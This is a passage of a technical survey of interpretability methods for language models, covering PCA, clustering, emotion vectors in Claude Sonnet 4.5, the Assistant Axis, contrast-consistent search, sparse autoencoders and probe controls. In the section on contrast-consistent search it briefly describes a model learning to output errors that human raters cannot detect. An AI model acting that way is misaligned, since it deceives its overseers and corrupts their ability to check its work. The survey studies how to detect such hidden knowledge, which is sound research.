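Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the concept vectors spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix V, the components are the eigenvectors of VᵀV. Each eigenvalue λ_i is the sum of the squared projections onto its component, and λ_i / Σλ is the share of the variance it explains. In the toy example the eigenvalues are 36 and 4, so the first component explains 90% of the variance.

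PCA doesn't name the components. A researcher has to notice that "elated" and "serene" lie at one end of the first component and call it "pleasantness". The sign of each component is arbitrary, so the pleasant end may have negative scores.

Researchers often measure how many dimensions a map has by counting the components needed to reach some share of the variance, such as 70%. Another measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², which is 1.22 in the toy example and would be 2 if both components explained equal shares. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applied the ratio to vectors for personas in the model Qwen3 and found that they varied along fewer effective directions after one kind of fine-tuning.

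Clustering sorts the vectors into groups. The usual algorithm, k-means, requires the number of groups, k, in advance. It places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With k = 2 and starting centres at elated and enraged, it separates the pleasant emotions from the unpleasant ones, and the squared distances from the vectors to their centres add up to 4. With starting centres at elated and serene, it groups elated with enraged and serene with gloomy. The squared distances then add up to 36, but the algorithm stops because every vector is closest to its own centre. Software therefore tries several random starts and keeps the result with the smallest sum.

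### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), from Anthropic, contains the best-known map of this kind. The researchers extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every emotion, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, each with a character who experiences that emotion. They then averaged the residual-stream activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across emotions.

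The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the top principal components of those activations (enough to explain 50% of their variance), and removed them from every emotion vector:

v′ = v − Σ_k (v · p_k) p_k

where p_k is the kth neutral component, scaled to length 1. The main findings held without this step. It isn't always an improvement, either. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used it on eight emotion vectors in two small Qwen models. It made the vectors better at recognising emotions but did not consistently help them predict whether a text was positive or negative. Neutral text may vary along some of the same directions as sentiment, in which case removing its components removes some of the signal.

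In Claude, related emotions had similar vectors, and opposites such as joy and sadness had negative cosines. With k = 10, k-means put joy with excitement and elation, sadness with grief and melancholy, and anger with hostility and frustration. The first principal component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. (Other plots in the same paper give 27% and 14%.)

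Psychologists have long described emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). For the 45 emotions that also appear in a 1977 human rating study, the first principal component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the arrangement of emotions across 14 layers. At each layer, they computed the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors, then measured how similar the resulting tables were between layers. This method, called representational similarity analysis, can detect the same arrangement even if the vectors have rotated. The arrangement was similar through most of the model, particularly from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

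### How much of the map comes from the words

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find their map particularly surprising and treated it as a sanity check on the vectors. They expected that a simple text-embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector, might produce a similar map from the stories or even from the emotion words alone.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) tested a version of this idea. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories following the original design, then ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without post-training. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors the model looks up for each token before any layer runs.

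| | Token embeddings | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and human valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained by the first two components | 23%, 15% | 27%, 13% |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

The tokens in the stories were therefore enough to produce much of the map before the model had done any processing. Deeper layers strengthened the valence axis, and arousal became a leading component only in those layers. Embeddings may still contain information about arousal, since PCA can miss a property that a supervised method would find. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) recovered both valence and arousal from word embeddings by fitting directions to human ratings, which PCA doesn't use.

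Arousal was also the less reliable axis. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) extracted emotion vectors from two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and ran each model on stories written by both. The best correlation with valence was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. For arousal, it was 0.45 and 0.41 on Gemma's stories but only 0.17 and 0.21 on Apertus's. Finding an arousal axis therefore depended more on which model had written the stories than on which model was processing them.

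### The search for a lasting emotional state

A map of emotion concepts doesn't show that the model, or the Assistant, is in any emotional state. The vectors in Claude mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current stretch of text. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood should differ from the tone of the reply, such as one from a user planning to drive all night without sleep. The emotion readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before the Assistant's reply (r = 0.11).

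They then generated dialogues in which each speaker's emotion was chosen independently. The model represented the current speaker's emotions along one set of directions and the other speaker's along another, nearly perpendicular set. The emotions were arranged in much the same way in both sets. Neither set was specific to the Assistant, since replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave almost the same vectors.

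Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more persistent emotional state by training a logistic-regression probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. On held-out dialogues, it identified the right emotion out of 15 between 71% and 83% of the time in four of the five conditions, and 39% of the time in the fifth, where the character discussed a neutral topic (chance was 6.7%). But its scores on ordinary documents were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. They concluded that the probe had probably overfitted to quirks of the dialogues. They suggested that if a lasting state exists, the model may represent it non-linearly, or use attention to retrieve it from earlier tokens when needed.

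A left–right axis might likewise track only the politics of whoever is speaking.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* mapped characters that models themselves play. Claude Sonnet 4 helped list 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and hive. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each played every role under five system prompts, answering the same 240 questions under each prompt. Another model judged how fully each response adopted the role. The researchers then averaged middle-layer activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play of each role, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

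Four components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Each vector is an average for one role, so it leaves out most of the variation between individual responses. On responses to ordinary chat prompts, the components of persona space explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Each role's alignment with it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end, but far from either extreme on the other top components.

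Later components matched less well across models. The second component correlated at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but neither model's version correlated with Gemma's above 0.61. In Qwen and Llama, it ran roughly from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers. The third component correlated at 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to either. Only the first component, which measured how much a character resembled an assistant, was clearly common to all three models.

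The researchers defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the full role-play vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. They recommend this definition for other models because the first component may not measure the same thing in them.

They then tracked the models' positions on the axis in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well (R² of 0.53–0.77), but barely predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). The drift may therefore depend more on what users say as such conversations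 develop than on any tendency of the model to keep drifting on its own. Other language models played all the users, so it isn't clear how often this happens with people.

*The Assistant Axis* also reports that these components probably exist before post-training. In the base version of Gemma, the first three had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct version, which was trained to be an assistant. However, both versions read the same responses, all written by the instruct model, and a pirate's answers use different words from a consultant's. The result is therefore good evidence that the two versions represent such texts similarly, but much weaker evidence that the base model would arrange its characters this way if it wrote their answers itself.

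### Semantic axes and human ratings

A map is easier to evaluate if there is a human one to compare it with. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. They compared 360 words on 32 scales, including some politically relevant ones such as free–unfree and equal–unequal. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale.

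For each scale they constructed a direction in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B from ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–terrible:

axis = (1/10) Σ_j (positive word_j − negative word_j)

Each word's vector was its average activation over four simple prompts, such as a request to define it. Kozlowski and Boutyline then projected the 360 words onto each axis and compared the results with the survey. The correlations were positive for all 32 scales, ranging from just over 0.3 to over 0.8.

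They also tested the relations between scales, which matter more for a worldview. If people tend to rate beautiful things as soft, the two scales are correlated in the survey, and the corresponding axes in the model should have a positive cosine. The cosines closely followed the survey correlations. Steering a word along one axis also shifted the model's ratings of it on neighbouring axes.

The first three components explained more than 45% of the variance in the 32 axes in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with the 9% that any three would explain if the axes were all perpendicular and equally long. Psychologists find a similar concentration in human ratings, which they usually summarise with three dimensions: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). In the models, the first component corresponded closely to evaluation. The second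 and third did not individually match the human dimensions, but the three components together covered a similar subspace.

This is the strongest evidence so far that relations between concepts in a model resemble those in people's minds. But the survey figures are averages over all respondents, which hide any disagreement between liberals and conservatives. A model could match them perfectly by learning what words mean to Americans in general. Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested only the default persona, and a political persona might change the axes.

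### The researcher's choices

The components depend on which concepts researchers choose to include. The roles in *The Assistant Axis* include few political types, so the absence of a left–right component among the first three is no evidence that the models lack one. A list of 275 politicians would probably have produced one. Results also differ between lists of personality traits. *The Assistant Axis* used 240 traits and found a first component running roughly from conscientious to impulsive. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used 385 trait directions and found a first component for intellectual refinement and competence, which explained 37% of the variance, and a second for interpersonal warmth, which explained 22%. The two studies also used different methods, so the lists may not fully explain the difference.

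Hollowell isolated the effect of the list by repeating the PCA on random subsets of 27 of the 171 emotions. In two out of three subsets, arousal was no longer the second component, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. For this reason, and because arousal settled as the second component only in the later layers, Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated.

One cause of this instability is that the second and third components in Gemma explained similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%. When two eigenvalues are almost equal, the vectors spread about equally in every direction within the plane, so a small change in the data can rotate the axes. The plane may be real even though neither axis has a fixed meaning. A component can also lose its meaning between layers. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the first component's correlation with valence in Gemma-4-E4B fell from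 its peak to near zero within a few layers on one set of stories, while the overall arrangement of the emotions changed only gradually.

Plots introduce another distortion. The first two components in the Claude study explain only 41% of the variance between emotions, so two emotions that are close together on a plot of those components may be far apart in the full space. The study's cluster plot uses UMAP, which is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours but stretches and compresses larger distances. A wide gap between two groups on that plot may therefore not correspond to a wide gap in the activations.

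The number of clusters is also arbitrary, because k-means always returns as many groups as the researcher requests. With k = 2, it would divide any list of policy positions into two groups. Sofroniew and colleagues tried several values of k and reported ten clusters because they were interpretable.

### Testing whether clusters are stable

The simplest test is to run k-means again with a different random seed, which changes the starting centres, and see whether the same groups return. The adjusted Rand index measures the agreement between two clusterings by looking at pairs of items. Suppose that there are T pairs, that one clustering puts A of them in the same group and the other B, and that both put S of them together. Then

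ARI = (S − AB/T) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/T)

The term AB/T is the number of pairs that both clusterings would group together by chance, given their group sizes. Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0 on average.

For example, one run might group joy, delight and calm together and put anger, rage and fear in a second group. Another run might put calm with the negative emotions instead. The six emotions form 15 pairs. The first run groups 6 of these pairs together and the second groups 7, with 4 pairs together in both runs. Chance agreement is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, so the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. With so few items, moving one changes the index a lot.

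Hollowell clustered Gemma's 171 emotion vectors with 50 random seeds and found an average agreement index of 0.686 between runs, with a minimum of 0.467. Groups centred on joy, anger and fear recurred, while emotions such as "infatuated", "embarrassed" and "bored" moved between clusters. Gemma's clusters had an average agreement of 0.660 with Anthropic's published clusters for Claude. The clusters from the two companies' models matched almost as closely as those from two runs on the same model, so most of the apparent difference between the models could be due to the clustering algorithm.

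Changing the seed does not change the data. To find out whether the clusters depend on the particular stories, a researcher can resample the stories several hundred times. Each time, the researcher draws a set of the same size at random with replacement, recomputes the concept vectors, clusters them again and calculates the index. Stories on the same topic resemble each other, so it is safer to draw whole topics, just as it is safer to keep all of a politician's tweets in the same half of a train–test split. Resampling the concepts shows how much the result depends on which concepts were chosen. When Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions with human ratings, the 95% interval for the valence correlation ran from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes the 0.81 found in Claude.

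Resampling can't reveal a bias that every sample shares. If one model wrote all the stories, each new sample will have the same style and stereotypes about how angry people behave. Only texts from another source can test for that, as van der Ben and colleagues did with their two sets of stories. Differences in method can also look like differences between models, which is why *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used the same extraction procedure and numerical precision for all twelve models it compared.

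Clusters can be perfectly stable without being real groups. K-means with two clusters will split the whole numbers from 1 to 100 near the middle almost every time, although there is no gap there. A high index between runs is therefore meaningful only when compared with the index for data with a similar overall spread but no clusters.

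## Discovering concepts without labels

A probe can find only what its labels describe, so a map of 171 emotions can't show a concept that isn't on the list. This is a serious limitation when looking for a worldview, because most political and moral claims have no agreed labels, and a model might organise political text along an axis that no political scientist has named. Unsupervised methods look for structure in the activations without using labels. Some search for a pattern that a particular kind of concept should follow, such as logical consistency. Others split activations into parts or sort them into groups, which the researcher then interprets.

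### Contrast-consistent search

Even where labels exist, they may be wrong. A model trained to produce text that people rate highly may learn to output errors that the raters can't detect, and a probe trained on the same people's labels would learn those errors too. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) therefore introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that separates true from false statements using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

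The method starts from yes/no questions. The researcher turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average of each set from its members. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average over all questions of

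[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part, consistency, is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, confidence, is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Without the confidence part, a probe that always output 0.5 would have a loss of 0. The table shows how the loss is calculated for the question about cats.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
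| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, this is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". With 0.1 and 0.8, it is 0.15, so the answer to whether cats are mammals is "No", which is wrong even though the loss is lower. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe using whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, which takes a small amount of information from the labels.

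"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets covering topics such as film reviews, news and common sense. Across five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The average excludes a sixth model because its training had included most of the datasets. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much between prompts as that of the models' answers. In one test, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Most of the other models' answers were barely affected, but this one case suggested that a probe could read something more reliable than the model's output.

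### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would be consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe does not track truth.

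They also proved that you can turn any existing probe into one that gives whatever answers you like. For each question where you want a different answer, you replace both probabilities p with 1 − p, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The original loss slightly favours low probabilities, so those two rows of the table have different losses. In the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues used, the losses are equal.

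The proofs show only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, and a language model might not represent "mentions an animal" in the right form. In practice, what CCS finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

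Farquhar and colleagues planted prominent features in prompts and checked whether unsupervised methods found them. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. CCS, PCA and k-means, applied to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, then did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. PCA and k-means instead accurately distinguished the two words, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Logistic regression trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations did contain information about whether they were positive.

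A second experiment randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" into the prompts. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, without representing her opinion.

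A third experiment rules out that explanation, because Alice never states her opinion of the text being classified. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, when she deliberately answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and they were fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. This result is less clear-cut than the other two, but it is the most relevant to worldviews, because the probes that went wrong had picked up an attitude that the prompt only described.

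The consistency requirement may also contribute little to the results. CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict, even though PCA has no consistency requirement. The results seem to come mostly from the paired texts, which cancel out whatever the two versions have in common.

CCS would have more trouble with politics than with facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups and cultures. For the pair "Taxes should rise" and "Taxes should not rise", a typical socialist and a typical libertarian both hold consistent, confident views. CCS might find either view, or that of whichever group the prompt suggests, because its loss would be equally low for each.

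### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for many concepts at once. They are based on the idea that a network represents more concepts than its activations have entries, and that only a few of these concepts are relevant to any one token. An SAE has two parts. For an activation h, the encoder computes a long list of feature values,

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then uses these values to rebuild the activation:

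ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the columns together are the dictionary. It often has 16 to 64 times as many features as the activation has entries. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the use of many features. For example, suppose a toy dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be written exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With λ = 0.1, the second penalty is 0.7 for the two-feature description and 0.5 for the single-feature one, so training favours the single feature. In another common design, called TopK, the encoder keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the second penalty is unnecessary.

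The features come without names. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual way to label them. A language model receives ten phrases that activate a given feature and ten that don't, and writes a short description of what the first ten have in common, such as "mentions of dogs". The SAE they used has 65,536 features, most of which already had descriptions.

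To find themes, Jiang and colleagues record which features are active anywhere in each document. The similarity of two documents is the number of features they share divided by the number active in either. If one document activates features for taxes, economics and formal language, and another activates taxes, economics and sarcasm, they share two of four features, so their similarity is 0.5. A clustering algorithm then groups similar documents, and a language model describes each group.

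They also look for pairs of features that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. As a test, they added a few machine-written texts, including conservative economic opinions in an academic style, to 990 ordinary ones. The feature pairs revealed the planted link between economics and conservatism. A frontier language model given the same texts and told to look for such links did not find them reliably.

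This is close to what someone studying worldviews would want, but the link was in the documents. Jiang and colleagues use the SAE to analyze text, and say explicitly that they are interpreting data, not the model. If the same method found that features for low taxes and gun rights tended to occur together, that might show only that American conservatives write about both.

### Sparse features against plain probes

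If SAE features correspond to a model's own concepts, they should be good building blocks for probes. A probe that chose from a few meaningful features would be less able to overfit than one with thousands of arbitrary numbers. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, from recognising politicians to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They included hard conditions with few examples, unbalanced classes, incorrect labels, or test texts that differed from the training texts.

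In most conditions, they tested whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had other methods. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its AUC on test data, first without and then with SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve AUC, even with few examples or unbalanced classes. In a direct comparison under normal conditions, SAE probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token in the prompt, not just the last, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too.

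SAE probes were often worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, and it was completely inactive on the French translation of the phrase. The feature represented something closer to an English expression than to the concept of a living room. A feature labelled "conservatism" might similarly respond to American political vocabulary and fail to activate on the same views in a British or French text.

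These results are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept that the researcher can already label. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs can help discover new concepts, because all 113 tasks came with labels. An SAE that detects politicians poorly could still help researchers notice a category that nobody had thought of.

### Features that change between runs

A discovered feature is more credible if a second run also finds it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

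Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each SAE had 16,384 features, and a feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. With more training, the share of these unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

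The unstable features mattered less individually. Removing them had little effect on the rebuilt activations or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many because unstable features are active less often. Labels for unstable features tended to describe word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while labels for stable features more often described phrases and broader meanings. This is encouraging for anyone looking for political concepts, provided they check which features recur.

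The unstable features changed direction from run to run, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space, so they were not pure noise. In the toy dictionary above, one run might produce (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which span the same plane. The plane may be real even though its axes have no fixed meaning, as with the two nearly equal components in Hollowell's emotion map.

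Reappearing features could still be the wrong ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones. If real activations behave similarly, an SAE would probably miss an unusual political attitude.

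Sensible labels don't show that an SAE has found concepts the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations with some of the SAEs' parts fixed at or near random values. The feature labels for these SAEs scored 0.87 for predicting when the features were active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also produce features with plausible labels.

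A worldview combines concepts, so it also matters whether features combine sensibly. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared words by the SAE features they share. Feature overlap grouped words into human categories such as "bird" no better than the original activations did, and for most categories it was almost unrelated to people's judgments of how typical each member is. When they put adjectives before nouns, features that were active on the noun alone disappeared, although "yellow shovel" should keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". If "conservative economist" doesn't keep the features of "economist", a researcher can't infer a combined outlook from a list of active features.

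### Very small dictionaries

One way to get more stable features is to train an SAE with far fewer of them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 features on the written reasoning of nine models. They averaged the activations over each sentence and allowed only a few features to be active at once. An SAE with so few features can't represent details of wording, so it has to capture the main ways in which sentences differ. This method works much like k-means on concept vectors, except that a sentence can belong to more than one group.

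For each feature, a language model read the 100 sentences that activated the feature most and 100 random sentences from the same group, and named their role in reasoning. Language models also scored each set of categories on how accurately they could sort sentences into it, how confident they were that the sentences fitted, and how distinct the categories were. The scores rose quickly up to 10–20 categories and more slowly after that. For one model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a label written by a person.

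Venhoff and colleagues retrained that model's 15-feature SAE with five random seeds. On average, 93.3% of the features matched between two runs at a cosine similarity above 0.7, about three times the rate that Paulo and Belrose found for a very large dictionary. The main directions evidently come from the activations rather than the random seed. But this doesn't establish that there are 15 kinds of reasoning, since the scores kept improving with more categories.

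A researcher could train such a dictionary on a model's answers to policy questions and see whether a feature for political leaning emerges. A small dictionary captures whatever varies most, so its features might instead represent topic, tone and length.

### Susceptibility clusters

SAEs and CCS both start from activations. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, group tokens by a different signal, which they call susceptibility. They make many small random changes to a trained model's weights, staying close to the original values. For each altered version w, they record a quantity φ(w) that depends on one attention head and the model's loss ℓ(w) when it predicts a particular token in its context. With L(w) as the average loss over all text, the susceptibility is

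χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Suppose φ is 1, 2 and 3 in three altered versions, and the loss on the token is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 above average. The covariance is −0.067, so the susceptibility is 0.067. Repeating this for every head gives each token a list of numbers. Two tokens have similar lists if predicting them depends on the heads in a similar way.

Gordon and colleagues computed these lists for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a very small model with 14 million parameters. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens. Unlike k-means, this method doesn't require choosing the number of groups in advance, and it can leave tokens ungrouped. It produced 510 groups, which a language model labelled and the researchers reviewed.

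The clusters reflected a token's role as well as its spelling. Asterisks that meant multiplication were in a different cluster from those that marked italics, while words such as "will", "must" and "should" were in the same cluster. Gordon and colleagues judged 30 random examples from each of twelve clusters to measure how coherent the clusters were. The table shows five of the twelve, leaving out unclear examples.

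| Theme | Examples on theme |
|---|---|
| "Be" as part of "to be" | 29 of 30 |
| Dashes between clauses | 25 of 27 |
| Symbols for emphasis or subscripts | 25 of 30 |
| "People" and similar nouns | 22 of 28 |
| Names of variables in equations | 23 of 30 |

Seven of the twelve clusters were more than 90% on theme, and only one was below 75%. Gordon and colleagues chose some of the twelve for being varied or for illustrating a type of pattern, so they aren't a random sample of the 510. But the ones chosen at random all scored above 90%.

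The themes are mostly grammar, mathematics, computer code, formatting and fixed phrases such as "United States". None of the published themes resembles an attitude, and the most meaningful are only about as abstract as "months and seasons". A 14-million-parameter model may contain little else. The same groups of tokens also remained clustered in larger models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but fresh searches in those models found fewer clusters. About half of the 510 clusters matched an SAE feature in a related model, so two quite different signals lead to some of the same patterns. This agreement makes it less likely that the patterns are artifacts of either method, but both methods use the same kind of text, and Gordon and colleagues theorize that the clusters reflect regularities in that text.

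### What the researcher still decides

The features an unsupervised method finds depend on how much data it uses and how that data is chosen. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. On one model, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations almost as well as the full-data SAE, but only 2% of its features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Choosing activations for variety instead of at random gave features whose labels were more accurate in 79% of comparisons, but which rebuilt the activations less well. Dozens of the susceptibility clusters concern school-style maths problems because one of the 13 text collections that Gordon and colleagues sampled in equal amounts consists of such problems.

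The size of the dictionary determines how broad the concepts are. A dictionary with 15 features gave categories of reasoning, while one with 65,536 gave descriptions as narrow as mentions of dogs. A researcher who expects a single left–right axis and one who expects dozens of separate issues could each choose a size that produces roughly that result.

Researchers' expectations re-enter most directly when the discovered features are labelled. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The labelling model's instructions also affect the result. Venhoff and colleagues asked a model what cognitive function a group of sentences served, so it was likely to name one even if the sentences shared none. Jiang and colleagues let users keep only the features whose labels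 resemble a chosen phrase, such as one about tone, before grouping documents. This is useful for exploring a collection, but if a user keeps only political features, the resulting groups will be political.

Unsupervised methods can still reveal things researchers weren't looking for. One SAE feature that Kantamneni and colleagues examined seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When they inspected the disputed sentences, most were ungrammatical, and they used a majority vote of three language models to estimate the share of wrong labels at 25%. Ordinary logistic regression revealed the same errors, but the SAE first led the researchers to look for them. This suggests using unsupervised methods to generate hypotheses about worldviews. If a political theme turns up, the researcher can hold its direction fixed and test it on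 new texts with independent labels, including texts that express the same view in different words.

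## Checking that the structure is in the model and not in the text or the probe

A direction that works on new texts can still reveal little about the model. Suppose a linear probe separates left-wing from right-wing passages with 90% accuracy, even for authors absent from its training data. The probe, rather than the model, may have learned the task from thousands of labelled examples. The words alone may be enough to identify the side, so that a program without access to the model would do as well. The token embeddings, which the model looks up before any layer runs, may already separate the two sides. Or the researcher may have tried so many layers and heads that one of them did well by chance. Ruling out each possibility requires a different comparison, and many studies make only one or two.

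### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible classifier with enough training data can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this capacity by training probes on a task with random answers, which the language model can't have learned.

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as adjective or singular noun. The control task instead gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever that word appeared. "Cat" might be tagged as an adverb and "run" as a proper noun throughout. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag, so it has to guess for words that were not in the training data.

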